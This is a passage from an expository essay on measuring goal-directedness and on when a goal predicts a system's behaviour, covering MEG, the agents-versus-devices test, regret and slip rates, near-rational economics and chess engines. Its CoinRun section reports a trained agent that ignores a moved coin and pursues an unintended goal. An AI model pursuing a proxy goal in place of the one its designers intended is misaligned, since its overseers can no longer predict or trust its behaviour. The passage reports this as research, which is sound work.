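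On the random path, giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln(1/4), or −138.6, which beats both hypotheses. The test gives a device a 92% probability only because the observer must choose between the two, which is a weakness of the test.

A second weakness is that the result depends on which rules the observer allows. The triangle's real program may not be among the rules that look one square ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider admitting every rule that a computer could follow, and giving shorter programs a higher prior. But "work out the best move towards the red balloon and make it" is itself such a rule. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of one fixed planning program, so no amount of evidence can favour the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount. Penalising slow programs restores the difference, but may make everything look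 like an agent, because the penalty applies to a device's planning and not to an agent's. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the prior on goals to compensate. None of these choices is neutral, and they accept that the probability is subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

### A goal against chance

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure with a simpler baseline, random guessing. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the gain in log score over that baseline from assuming that a system pursues a given goal with some level of competence.

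This requires a forecast of what an imperfect pursuer of the goal would do. Many policies could earn the same average payoff, and MEG uses the most random of them, because it assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, this is the soft-optimal policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action) = e^(β × payoff of that action) / (sum of e^(β × payoff) over all the actions).

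The rationality parameter β sets the level of competence. At 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the policy settles on the best action. When a system makes several decisions, the payoff of an action includes what the system can expect later if it goes on choosing in the same imperfect way. The definition is then

Each decision is scored as ln P(action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions), and the scores are summed over the decisions. MEG is the highest average of this sum over all values of β.

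The calculation has a single peak, at the β where the soft-optimal policy earns the same average payoff as the system. MacDermott and colleagues find this β by starting from any value, raising it if the soft-optimal policy earns less than the system, and lowering it if the policy earns more.

In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. With a payoff of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The soft-optimal probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). With β = ln 2, this is 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, so a soft-optimal mouse also earns 0.6 on average. This forecast has an average log score of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite and MEG is 0.69 nats.

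MEG can also be read as an amount of evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the soft-optimal forecast makes that result about 7 times as probable as coin-tossing does. For ten out of ten, the ratio is 1,024. The maximum score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions, so it rises with the size of the task. A score of 5 nats is therefore more than the mouse can reach with its single choice, but low for a long game.

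A payoff has no natural unit, so a measure of this kind shouldn't change if we record the cheese as worth 2 instead of 1. MEG doesn't change, because its formula uses β and the payoff only as a product. Doubling the payoffs to +2 and −2 halves the best β and leaves the policy, and therefore the score, unchanged. Adding a constant to every payoff also leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. If β were fixed at 1, as it in effect is in some earlier methods, a mouse that always goes to the cheese would score −0.13 with the original payoffs and −0.018 with the doubled ones, and so would seem keener on the same cheese.

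Because β may be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The unsigned score makes sense for forecasting, since an observer can predict a mouse known to avoid cheese as well as one known to seek it.

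MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The player starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. A wind blows the player one extra square upwards 30% of the time. The payoff is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. They computed one score for each policy using this payoff, and another using whichever payoff a small neural network found to fit the behaviour best.

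The first experiment tested policies that were progressively more random. With 10% random moves, the score for the true payoff was 2.4. It fell to 0.5 at 40% and to almost nothing from 60% upwards. The score for the best-fitting payoff was 26.1 at 10%, 6.2 at 40% and 1.0 at 60%. The gap probably arises because a soft-optimal policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a player who sometimes moves at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else. With the true payoff, only a low β can account for the steps near the edge, and a low β predicts the rest of the path badly. A payoff chosen to fit the behaviour can avoid this problem by making the cliff matter less.

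In the second experiment the players were optimal, and the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true payoff | Score for the best-fitting payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets easier to reach, more policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score for the true payoff roughly halves overall, although it rises a little from three squares to four. All four players are optimal, so optimality alone doesn't guarantee that the goal predicts much.

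MEG compares a goal with chance, not with a mechanism. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse always goes right because it has a stiff left leg. The cheese goal gets the full 0.69 nats, but the forecast "it will go right" would get the same score. A high score therefore shows that the goal is informative, but not how much a model of the mechanism could improve the prediction. Orseau and colleagues do compare the goal with a mechanism, but they leave out chance, the baseline that the random path needed. With either method, an observer can compute log scores for the goal, the mechanism and chance from the same record.

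### Too many goals fit

Both tests can search over many goals instead of starting from one, but the search always succeeds if the list of goals is long enough. For example, any system is perfectly optimal for a goal that assigns a payoff of 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to anything else. This goal is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the system will do.

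MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes, such as which squares the player reaches, rather than over actions. They point out that measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it outputs would tell us little. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals, which Orseau and colleagues can do by giving them a lower prior.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, or picking a payoff at random and then finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. A stricter version uses sparse payoffs, which reward only a few states or moves, because earning them usually requires planning several steps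 ahead. In small random environments with ten states and four actions, the best single clue to how a policy was produced was whether it ever stayed in the same state. Policies made for a payoff did so less often. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models, and it could tell whether fine-tuning had scored the model on every word fragment or on only one per text. This distinguishes two kinds of training, but it is far from showing which model has goals, let alone what they are.

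Even when goals concern outcomes, behaviour can fit a narrower goal better than the true one. This is why the right-hand column of the CliffWorld table stays high. When the goal region has four squares, the player always heads for the nearest ones. Few policies do well at reaching only those squares, so the narrow goal scores higher than the real one, even though all four squares give the player the same payoff. The narrow goal also predicts the player's behaviour better until something blocks the nearest squares. Then the narrow goal predicts that the player will keep trying to reach them, while the real goal predicts that it will go to the others.

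MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about more distant goals. If a system's actions can affect some distant outcome only through certain intermediate events, then its behaviour fits some goal about the intermediate events at least as well as it fits any goal about the distant outcome. For example, if a commuter can reach the office only by train and always arrives by nine, a preference for certain trains predicts their behaviour at least as well as the goal of arriving by nine. This result helps with detecting long-term goals, because they must already show in short-term behaviour, but it doesn't help with identifying which goal that behaviour reflects.

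### The coin moves

To tell candidate goals apart, one can observe the system where they call for different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase the rewards it earns, and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end predicted the agent's behaviour equally well.

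When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the coin and the right-hand end are equally likely to be the agent's goal, and that the agent has a 0.9 probability of going to whichever is its goal. A million ordinary levels would leave the odds even, because both goals predict the same behaviour there. One level in which the agent ignores a coin to one side of its path makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the right-hand end, and a second makes them 81 to 1.

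How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to which goal it pursues. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, since a player can run into the coin by accident. The small difference could come from the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Going to "the right-hand end" could mean moving right or going to the wall, because the training levels ended in a wall with the coin next to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, which favours "move right" over "go to the wall". The experiment also casts doubt on reading the goal from the network's internals. During training, a second part of the network estimated how much reward lay ahead, and it gave its highest estimates to positions just before the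 wall. Someone who took those estimates for the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stop there.

A related experiment separated colour from shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Its training rewards had been correct throughout and were equally compatible with either choice.

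More varied training can remove the ambiguity before the agent learns the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic result, and an agent trained there with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Mazes needed more variety. An agent trained with the cheese near the top right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region. There is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

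Langosco and colleagues also used the device-and-agent test to distinguish two ways a system can fail in new surroundings. They used a small grid and treated every open square as a possible goal. A policy that reliably went to where the target used to be scored −14.1 as an agent and −30 as a device. A policy that had memorised one path, and moved at random when off it, scored −72 as an agent and −69 as a device, which gives it about a 7% probability of being an agent. The first policy was still competent and predictable from a goal, though not the one its designers intended, while the second had lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

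### Goals and mistakes

Moving the coin shows whether an agent wants it only if the agent pursues its goals competently. An incompetent agent might run past a coin it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can distinguish such an agent from a competent one with a different goal.

They treat a person as a goal combined with a decision method, which turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the actions. The faulty route planner, which searches as if no road were faster than 90 km/h, shows how many combinations fit:

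- The goal is the fastest route, and the method is a search that underestimates motorways.
- The goal is to return exactly the routes that the planner does return, and the method is perfect.
- The planner has no goal, and its method returns those same routes whatever the goal.
- The goal is the slowest route, and the method gets everything backwards, doing for each goal what the faulty search would do for the opposite one.

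All four give the same route for every request, so no further requests can tell them apart.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. If a goal and a method fit the behaviour, applying the method to the goal generates it, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The second and third combinations need only that program and a line or two more, which puts them among the simplest explanations. The first and fourth differ by a reversal of signs, so their programs are nearly equal in length, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

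This part of the argument is a proof, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. The claim that a sensible account of a person is longer than the empty ones is only a plausible conjecture. A sensible account has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes.

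Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires added assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People share many of these, which would explain why they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. The two tests also rest on such assumptions, one that mistakes occur at a constant rate and the other that serious mistakes are rare. Wrong assumptions can mislead badly when mistakes are systematic. If someone puts off a task every day, an observer who expects random mistakes will conclude that the person doesn't want to do it.

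Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a serious problem for a machine meant to help people get what they want, but less of a problem for forecasting. It assumes an observer who already knows everything the person would do and has only to work out what the person wants. A forecaster has an incomplete record of behaviour, and explanations that fit that record equally well can make different forecasts. "It wants to return the routes on this list" gives no forecast for a trip that isn't on the list. "It wants the fastest route but underestimates motorways" does, and the next trip can prove it wrong. No trip can distinguish this second explanation from the version with all the signs reversed, but the two always make the same forecast, so choosing the wrong one doesn't make the forecasts less accurate.

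Confusing a system's goal with its mistakes would matter if the system improved. Suppose an engineer replaced a route planner's faulty search with a perfect one and kept the goal. The planner would return the fastest routes if its goal had been to find them, but the slowest if its goal had been to find those. Predicting a more capable successor from its predecessor's behaviour therefore requires knowing which part was the goal and which was the mistake.

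### Can the measurement be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone.

It is often unclear how finely to specify a goal, because one can always add another condition, and behaviour that fits the shorter description will often fit the longer one too. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by some margin, or to win it within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it is unclear whether gaining the legal rights to some cheese would satisfy it. In CoinRun, the description of the agent's goal changed from reaching the coin to reaching the right-hand end, and then to moving right whether or not there is a wall. Further tests could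 divide it again.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure confuses wanting something with being able to get it. A stone that wanted cheese couldn't move towards it, so its best behaviour would look the same as random behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in that case.

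Their third argument adds a second mouse that competes for the cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do, and the rival is forming expectations too. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use describe one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, and the known methods for several decision-makers need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

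These are good reasons to doubt that a system has one true goal that a measurement could find. They are much weaker against the claim that a particular goal is useful to a particular observer, which can be checked if it specifies what the observer knows, which goals and what kind of mistakes the observer allows for, which rival forecast the goal has to beat, and in which situations. For an observer who knows where the cheese is and expects soft-optimal mistakes, the cheese goal predicts the 80% mouse 0.19 nats per choice better than a coin toss does, but for an observer who doesn't know where the cheese is, it does no better than a coin toss. Anyone who repeats either calculation will get the same answer. Dennett's claim that the intentional stance objectively works or fails on a given system is easiest to defend when stated this way.

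Stated this way, the puzzles are easier to handle. A goal doesn't help anyone predict the stone, so zero is the right score whatever the goal. With two mice, an observer may be unable to compute the best move, but the observer's forecasts still have a log score, and if that score is poor, the goal isn't much use to that observer. Two descriptions of a goal that never disagree in the stated situations get the same score there, so it doesn't matter which one the observer uses.

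Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this position. They say they are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Their remaining objection is that somebody has to choose the situations in which to score a system. An observer who scored the CoinRun agent only on its training levels would get an exact and repeatable number for "it wants the coin", but that number would not help predict what the agent does once the coin is moved.

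## How close to optimal must a system be?

Even when a forecaster has found the right goal and knows in which situations they will use it to make predictions, no single level of regret marks the point where the goal stops predicting the system's behaviour well. The same regret can come from a system that usually takes the best action or from one that never does, as in the example of the two route planners. A forecaster can still work out the limit for a particular task from the payoff gap and the accuracy of the forecast they would otherwise rely on.

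### Regret divided by the payoff gap

Suppose the best action leads by at least D at every decision. Whenever the system takes another action, it loses at least D. If it does this in a share s of its decisions, its expected regret e is at least s × D. Therefore

slip rate ≤ e / D.

Knowing that a system is "99% optimal" doesn't help much in predicting its actions unless one also knows the payoff gap between the best action and the next best. For example, if payoffs run from 0 to 1, a system with a regret of 0.01 misses the best action at most 10% of the time when the gap is 0.10. When the gap is 0.02, it may miss half the time, and when the gap is 0.01 or less, it may miss every time.

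Payoff gaps usually vary from one decision to the next, so dividing the regret by the average gap can give the wrong slip rate. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the regret is 0.01. Dividing 0.01 by the average gap of 0.5 gives a slip rate of 2%. But the system might choose wrongly whenever the gap is below 0.14 and correctly otherwise. Its wrong choices would then lose 0.07 on average, so its regret would be 0.14 × 0.07, or about 0.01, and its slip rate would be 14%.

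*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the spread of gaps across situations with a number, ζ, which is larger when near-ties are rarer. For example, the share of decisions with a gap below t might be t^ζ. If ζ is 3, only one decision in a thousand has a gap below 0.1, and a system with a regret of 0.01 can slip on at most 4% of decisions. If ζ is 1/3, nearly half the decisions have a gap below 0.1, and a system with the same regret can slip on up to 45% of them.

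These are worst cases, but real systems tend to make mistakes when actions are close in value. If a system estimates the value of each action to within 0.01, it can pick the wrong one only when the gap is 0.02 or less. The soft-optimal policy also errs more often when the gap is small, choosing the worse of two actions with probability 1 / (1 + e^(βD)). The table shows a soft-optimal system with β = 50 at three gaps. The last column is the negated average log score of a forecaster who knows the goal, the gap and β.

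| Payoff gap | Slip rate | Regret | Forecaster's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.0007 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 27% | 0.0054 | 0.58 |
| 0.004 | 45% | 0.0018 | 0.69 |

This system's regret never exceeds 0.0056, whatever the gap. Yet its goal predicts its behaviour almost perfectly at the largest gap and hardly better than a coin toss at the smallest. Regret is also lower at the smallest gap than at the middle one, although the predictions are worse, so less regret doesn't always mean better predictions.

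### Many decisions in a row

When a system makes a series of decisions, the payoff gap at each step is the payoff lost by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally afterwards. Total regret is the expected sum of such losses over the steps the system takes. The expected number of suboptimal actions is therefore at most the total regret divided by the smallest gap.

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, use a similar inequality to analyse an algorithm that learns from a fixed record of past decisions. They count the steps along an optimal system's path at which the learned policy would act differently. The expected count is at most the algorithm's total error divided by the gap.

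Their proof requires a single best action in every situation, and they give an example of what can happen when two actions tie. One of the value estimates the algorithm considers fits all its data and rates two actions equally, at 1. The first action does lead to a reward of 1, but the second leads somewhere the data never covered, where the reward is 0. The algorithm may choose the second, and more data of the same kind would not prevent this. A forecaster who knew only the real rewards would therefore be too confident that the algorithm would choose the first.

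Dividing a task into smaller steps also makes the gaps smaller. A driver who misses a turn might lose a minute, because the next turn will do nearly as well. If someone recorded the position of the steering wheel ten times a second, almost every choice would make nearly no difference to the journey time, since the driver could correct it a moment later. The driver's goal would predict the destination well but the movements of the wheel badly. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) makes the related point that the gap measures the loss from a single departure from the best action, not the difference in value between two whole policies. A driver who misses every turn can lose far more time than the gap at any one of them.

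### Flat payoffs

Many choices are matters of degree, such as what price to charge, and then there is no second-best action with a clear gap below the best. Near the top of a smooth curve, the payoff is almost flat. If a* is the best choice and a is the system's choice, the loss is approximately

c(a − a*)² / 2,

where c measures how sharply the payoff curves. Averaging over many choices gives the regret e, and rearranging gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the best choice:

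√(2e / c).

Because of the square root, a small loss allows a much larger difference in behaviour. The firm described earlier earns (p − 20)(100 − p) at a price of p, which is 1,600 at the best price of 60. Any other price loses (p − 60)², so c is 2. If the firm accepts a loss of 1% of its profit, or 16, its price can be up to 4 away from the best one. It could charge anything from 56 to 64, and its sales would range from 44 items down to 36, which is 10% either side of the best figure. To halve the range of prices, it would have to cut the loss it accepts to a quarter.

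The effect is worse for the economist's forecast of how the firm responds to a tax. A firm that ignores the tax of 10 per item and keeps charging 60 earns 1,200 instead of 1,225, a loss of 2%. A tax of 2 raises the best price by only 1, and a firm that ignores it loses less than 0.07% of the profit it could make. That firm is very close to optimal, yet the forecast that it will raise its price is wrong. With a tax of 40, however, a firm that still charged 60 would make no profit. The goal therefore predicts a system's response to large changes better than its response to small ones.

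Economists call such behaviour near-rational. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that when firms leave their prices or wages unchanged after a shock, each firm's loss is proportional to the square of the shock, while the effect on output and employment is proportional to the shock itself. A small shock can therefore affect the whole economy even though each firm would gain very little by adjusting. In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption to Near-Rational Alternatives*, Cochrane (1989) calculated how much consumers would lose by spending exactly their income in each period instead of following the optimal rule of basing spending on expected long-run income. In the settings that popular tests of the theory assumed, the loss typically ranged from less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter. He concluded that the theory made no reliable predictions for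 those tests if consumers could ignore losses this small.

Cochrane suggested treating the range of choices with trivial losses as a model's "economic standard errors". A forecaster can do the same with any goal. If the firm might tolerate a 1% loss, "between 56 and 64" is a better forecast than "60". When the range includes the behaviour predicted by every plausible hypothesis, knowing the goal doesn't help to choose between them. This is true of Cochrane's consumers, because simply spending one's income comes within a dollar of the result of the optimal rule.

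### How much could a rival improve the forecast?

Suppose a system chooses between two actions, one of which is better, and slips at a known rate s. A forecaster who knows which action is better, and knows s, has an average loss of

−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

The goal-based forecast loses an average of 0.50 nats per decision at a slip rate of 20%, 0.20 at 5% and 0.056 at 1%. A coin-toss forecast loses 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0, so no other forecast, even one made by running an exact copy of the system, can improve on the goal-based forecast by more than the loss given here for each slip rate.

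The limit rises with the number of options, because a forecaster who expects a slip must also guess which wrong action the system will take. If all the wrong actions are equally likely, this adds s × ln(number of wrong actions) to the limit.

| Slip rate | 2 options | 10 options | 30 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.090 |
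| Random guessing | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

These figures assume a single best action. If four actions are equally good, the goal alone leaves a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even when the system is perfect. That makes the system much harder to predict than one that chooses wrongly between two options a fifth of the time. Ties also affect MEG, since MacDermott and colleagues show that a policy reaches the maximum score when it is the only optimal one (or the only worst one). A mechanistic forecast helps most here, because a program usually breaks ties by some fixed rule. However, ties don't matter if the forecaster cares only about the payoff.

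A rival can improve on the goal-based forecast only if the system's slips have a pattern. Suppose a system slips 5% of the time, always in a recognisable tenth of situations, where it is right only half the time. A forecaster who recognises those situations loses 0.69 nats in each of them and nothing elsewhere, an average of 0.07. A goal-based forecaster who knows only the overall slip rate loses 0.20 on average, so about two-thirds of that loss is avoidable.

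A forecaster can estimate the avoidable part without understanding the mechanism. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains a method for data in which each situation occurs many times. A simple table of what usually happened in each situation comes close to the smallest error that any forecaster could achieve from the same information. A model's completeness is then the share of the possible improvement over a crude baseline that the model achieves:

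completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

In the example, with a coin toss as the baseline, the goal's completeness is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.69 − 0.07), or about 79%. Liang reports that economic models were nearly complete in several laboratory problems, including predicting the sure payment that people consider as good as a given lottery and how often people cooperate when they play the same game repeatedly. These models assume that people pursue a goal, although the better ones also include systematic mistakes, such as misjudging probabilities.

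Completeness is relative to the information in the table. Liang points out that if people value the same lottery differently depending on how it is described, no model that uses only the prizes and their probabilities can predict them perfectly. Improving the forecast then requires a new measurement rather than a better formula. For a machine, the new measurement could be its internal activity. A goal might therefore predict a machine's behaviour as well as any forecast based on the visible situation, but less well than one based on internal activity.

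### From single choices to whole paths

Small slip rates add up over a long series of decisions. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a slip, the forecast "it will take the best action every time" has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being right for all 100 steps. At a slip rate of 5% the chance is 0.6%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. An early slip may also put the system in a situation the forecaster hadn't considered, which may make the rest of the forecast useless.

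The outcome can be much easier to forecast than the path. Suppose the 100 steps are turns on a long drive, and the driver loses one minute getting back on course after each mistake. The driver will be one minute late on average, with about a 2% chance of being more than three minutes late. Someone waiting at the destination can forecast the arrival time very accurately, although someone trying to list every turn would probably get at least one wrong.

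This depends on the driver being able to recover. If a single mistake ruins the task, as when a climber lets go of the rope, the 37% is also the chance of success. In the setting that Chen and Jiang analyse, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so one early deviation in a task of 100 steps could lose nearly 100 in total reward. A forecaster needs to know the largest loss a slip could cause to derive a limit on regret from the slip rate, and the smallest to derive a limit on the slip rate from regret.

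### When the goal beats its rivals

A forecast based on a system's goal is better than the alternative when it has smaller errors in the situations where the forecaster will use it, after allowing for the data and effort each requires. How close to optimal the system must be therefore depends on the alternative.

Suppose a simplified model of a system's internals predicts 97% of its choices between two actions. A forecaster who uses the model and knows its error rate has an average log loss of 0.13 nats per decision. Predicting from the goal does better if the system chooses the worse action for that goal less than 3% of the time. If engineers improve the model until it predicts 99.9% of the choices, the system's error rate must be below 0.1% for the goal to predict better. The threshold becomes 30 times stricter even though the system hasn't changed.

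A behavioural model has to learn from a record, and the closer the system is to optimal, the longer that record must be for the model to beat a goal-based forecast. Suppose a system always does the same thing in the same situation, so that a complete record would predict it perfectly. The behavioural model starts by giving two possible actions equal probability. After n observations of the same choice in a situation, it gives that choice a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2), by the same reasoning used for the device hypothesis in the test of agents and devices. The table shows how many observations of each situation the model needs to beat a goal-based forecast that is given the slip rate.

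| Slip rate | Goal's loss (nats) | Sightings of each situation needed | Share of new situations at which the goal wins anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1 | above 72% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 4 | above 29% |
| 1% | 0.056 | 17 | above 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 125 | above 1.1% |

With a thousand different situations and a slip rate of 1%, the behavioural model needs 17,000 observations to predict as well as a forecaster who uses only the goal and the slip rate. The last column assumes that the record is already complete for familiar situations and that the model can only guess in new ones. Even then, for a system with a 1% slip rate, the goal gives better predictions than the model if more than 8% of future situations are new. A behavioural model that generalised from similar situations would do better, but how much better depends on whether the similarities it has found still hold.

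*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured how well such generalisation works by comparing two economic models of how people value lotteries with two flexible statistical methods that assume nothing about people's goals. When every method was fitted and tested on the same group of people, the statistical methods were slightly more accurate for most groups. The paper then fitted the methods on some groups, tested them on others, and divided each error by an estimate of the best achievable error in the new group. The middle range of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, an economic model that allows for misjudged probabilities and different attitudes to losses and gains, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, one of the statistical methods.

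The ranges start at the same point, so the statistical method sometimes carries over just as well, but it can fail much more badly. Andrews and colleagues found that these worse failures happened mainly when the new group had faced different lotteries. When they used only groups that had seen the same lotteries, all the methods had nearly identical ranges, so new people alone were no special problem for the statistical methods. This is what one would expect if the economic models had captured something about what people want and the statistical methods had learned what people do with particular lotteries.

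The goal keeps this advantage only if it still describes the system in new situations. Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident that a system will pursue a goal, but in some new situations the system does the opposite 99% of the time. The forecaster's average loss on those decisions is 4.56 nats, more than six times the loss from a 50% forecast. If such situations make up 5% of all decisions, they add 0.23 nats to the average loss, which is four times the loss when the system pursues the goal everywhere with a slip rate of 1%. The CoinRun agent, which ran past the moved coin, is an example of such a system.

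Accuracy and effort have no common unit, so weighing them against each other requires a judgement about the purpose of the forecast. An improvement of 0.05 nats per decision may justify years of work for someone trading on the forecasts but make no difference to someone waiting for a delivery. A forecaster can also combine the goal with facts about the mechanism. For example, "the fastest route, as if no road were faster than 90 km/h" adds one such fact and is nearly as easy to use as the goal alone. Prospect theory similarly adds a few systematic errors to a model of people pursuing what they value.

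### Rare failures

A system can have low average regret and still make rare but terrible mistakes. For example, two systems might each make a million decisions. One makes a mistake in 1% of them, and each mistake adds 0.01 to its total regret. The other makes a single mistake, which adds 100. Both have an average regret of 0.0001 per decision.

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* makes a similar distinction about people. A small average loss can mean that everyone occasionally makes serious mistakes, or that a few people make them constantly. In a large population, even occasional mistakes mean that some people are doing badly at any given moment, and the same is true of the copies of a program that runs in a million copies.

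By the same reasoning as for the payoff gap, a system with regret e makes mistakes that lose at least L in at most e / L of its decisions. A regret of 0.0001 allows a loss of 100 at most once in a million decisions. But regret is hard to measure when large losses are rare. If a system gets through 1,000 test decisions without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as 0.3%, since a system with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. If each disaster loses 100, the system's true regret could be 0.3 when its measured regret is close to zero.

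The average log score is no better at detecting rare failures. Suppose disasters happen once in a million decisions, and one forecaster gives them the correct probability while another gives one in a billion. Their average scores differ by about six millionths of a nat per decision, which is far too small to show up in an ordinary test, even though their probabilities for the event that matters most differ by a factor of a thousand.

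A model of the mechanism may therefore be worth building even when it can hardly improve the average. If the faulty route planner returns a slower route on 1% of trips, knowing about its 90 km/h assumption improves the forecast by at most 0.056 nats per trip. But a forecaster who knows about the assumption can identify those trips in advance, which would matter to an ambulance service, because they are the ones where a long stretch of motorway would have been fastest. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) found that people's large mistakes can also have a pattern, by training a neural network to predict them in chess. Forecasters can score their forecasts separately on the decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, so that thousands of easy decisions don't swamp the few dangerous ones.

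## What do chess games show about where goals stop predicting?

Chess suits this question because both players clearly want to win, or failing that to draw. Programs called engines now play far better than any person, so they can estimate how much each move gains or loses, and websites record the moves of players of every strength. Someone forecasting these players' moves therefore has an advantage over them, unlike someone forecasting the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

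Each player has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. In 2020, the average rating on Lichess, a free site where people had played over a billion games, was about 1500, and a tenth of players were above 2000. A player rated 400 above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points.

### Predicting people with an engine

Besides predicting mistakes, McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often a program picks the move a person played. They built nine test sets, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each set came from 10,000 games between two players in the same band. They dropped the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the player's clock. That left about 500,000 positions per set.

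Using a chess engine's top choice to predict a player's move amounts to predicting that the player will make the best move. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searches through possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran it at every depth from 1 to 15 half-moves, and it matched the human move 33 to 41% of the time. At its deepest setting, it matched players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. A position typically has 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right roughly 5% of the time. Predicting from the goal therefore works much better than chance, but it is wrong more often than right.

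Every version of Stockfish predicted the strongest players best, even the versions weakened by limiting how far ahead they searched. The highest accuracy was 39.1% for the version that looked one half-move ahead, 35.4% for the one that looked five ahead, and 41.1% for the one that looked fifteen ahead. The strongest version was the best predictor for players of almost any level. Limiting the search is a simple guess at how people fall short, much like the 90 km/h assumption in the faulty route planner. The guess seems to be wrong, since people's mistakes don't look like those of an engine that stops searching early.

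Leela, an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. Versions from different stages of its training matched between 26% and 46% of human players' moves. Each version's match rate hardly depended on the players' ratings. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

### Maia

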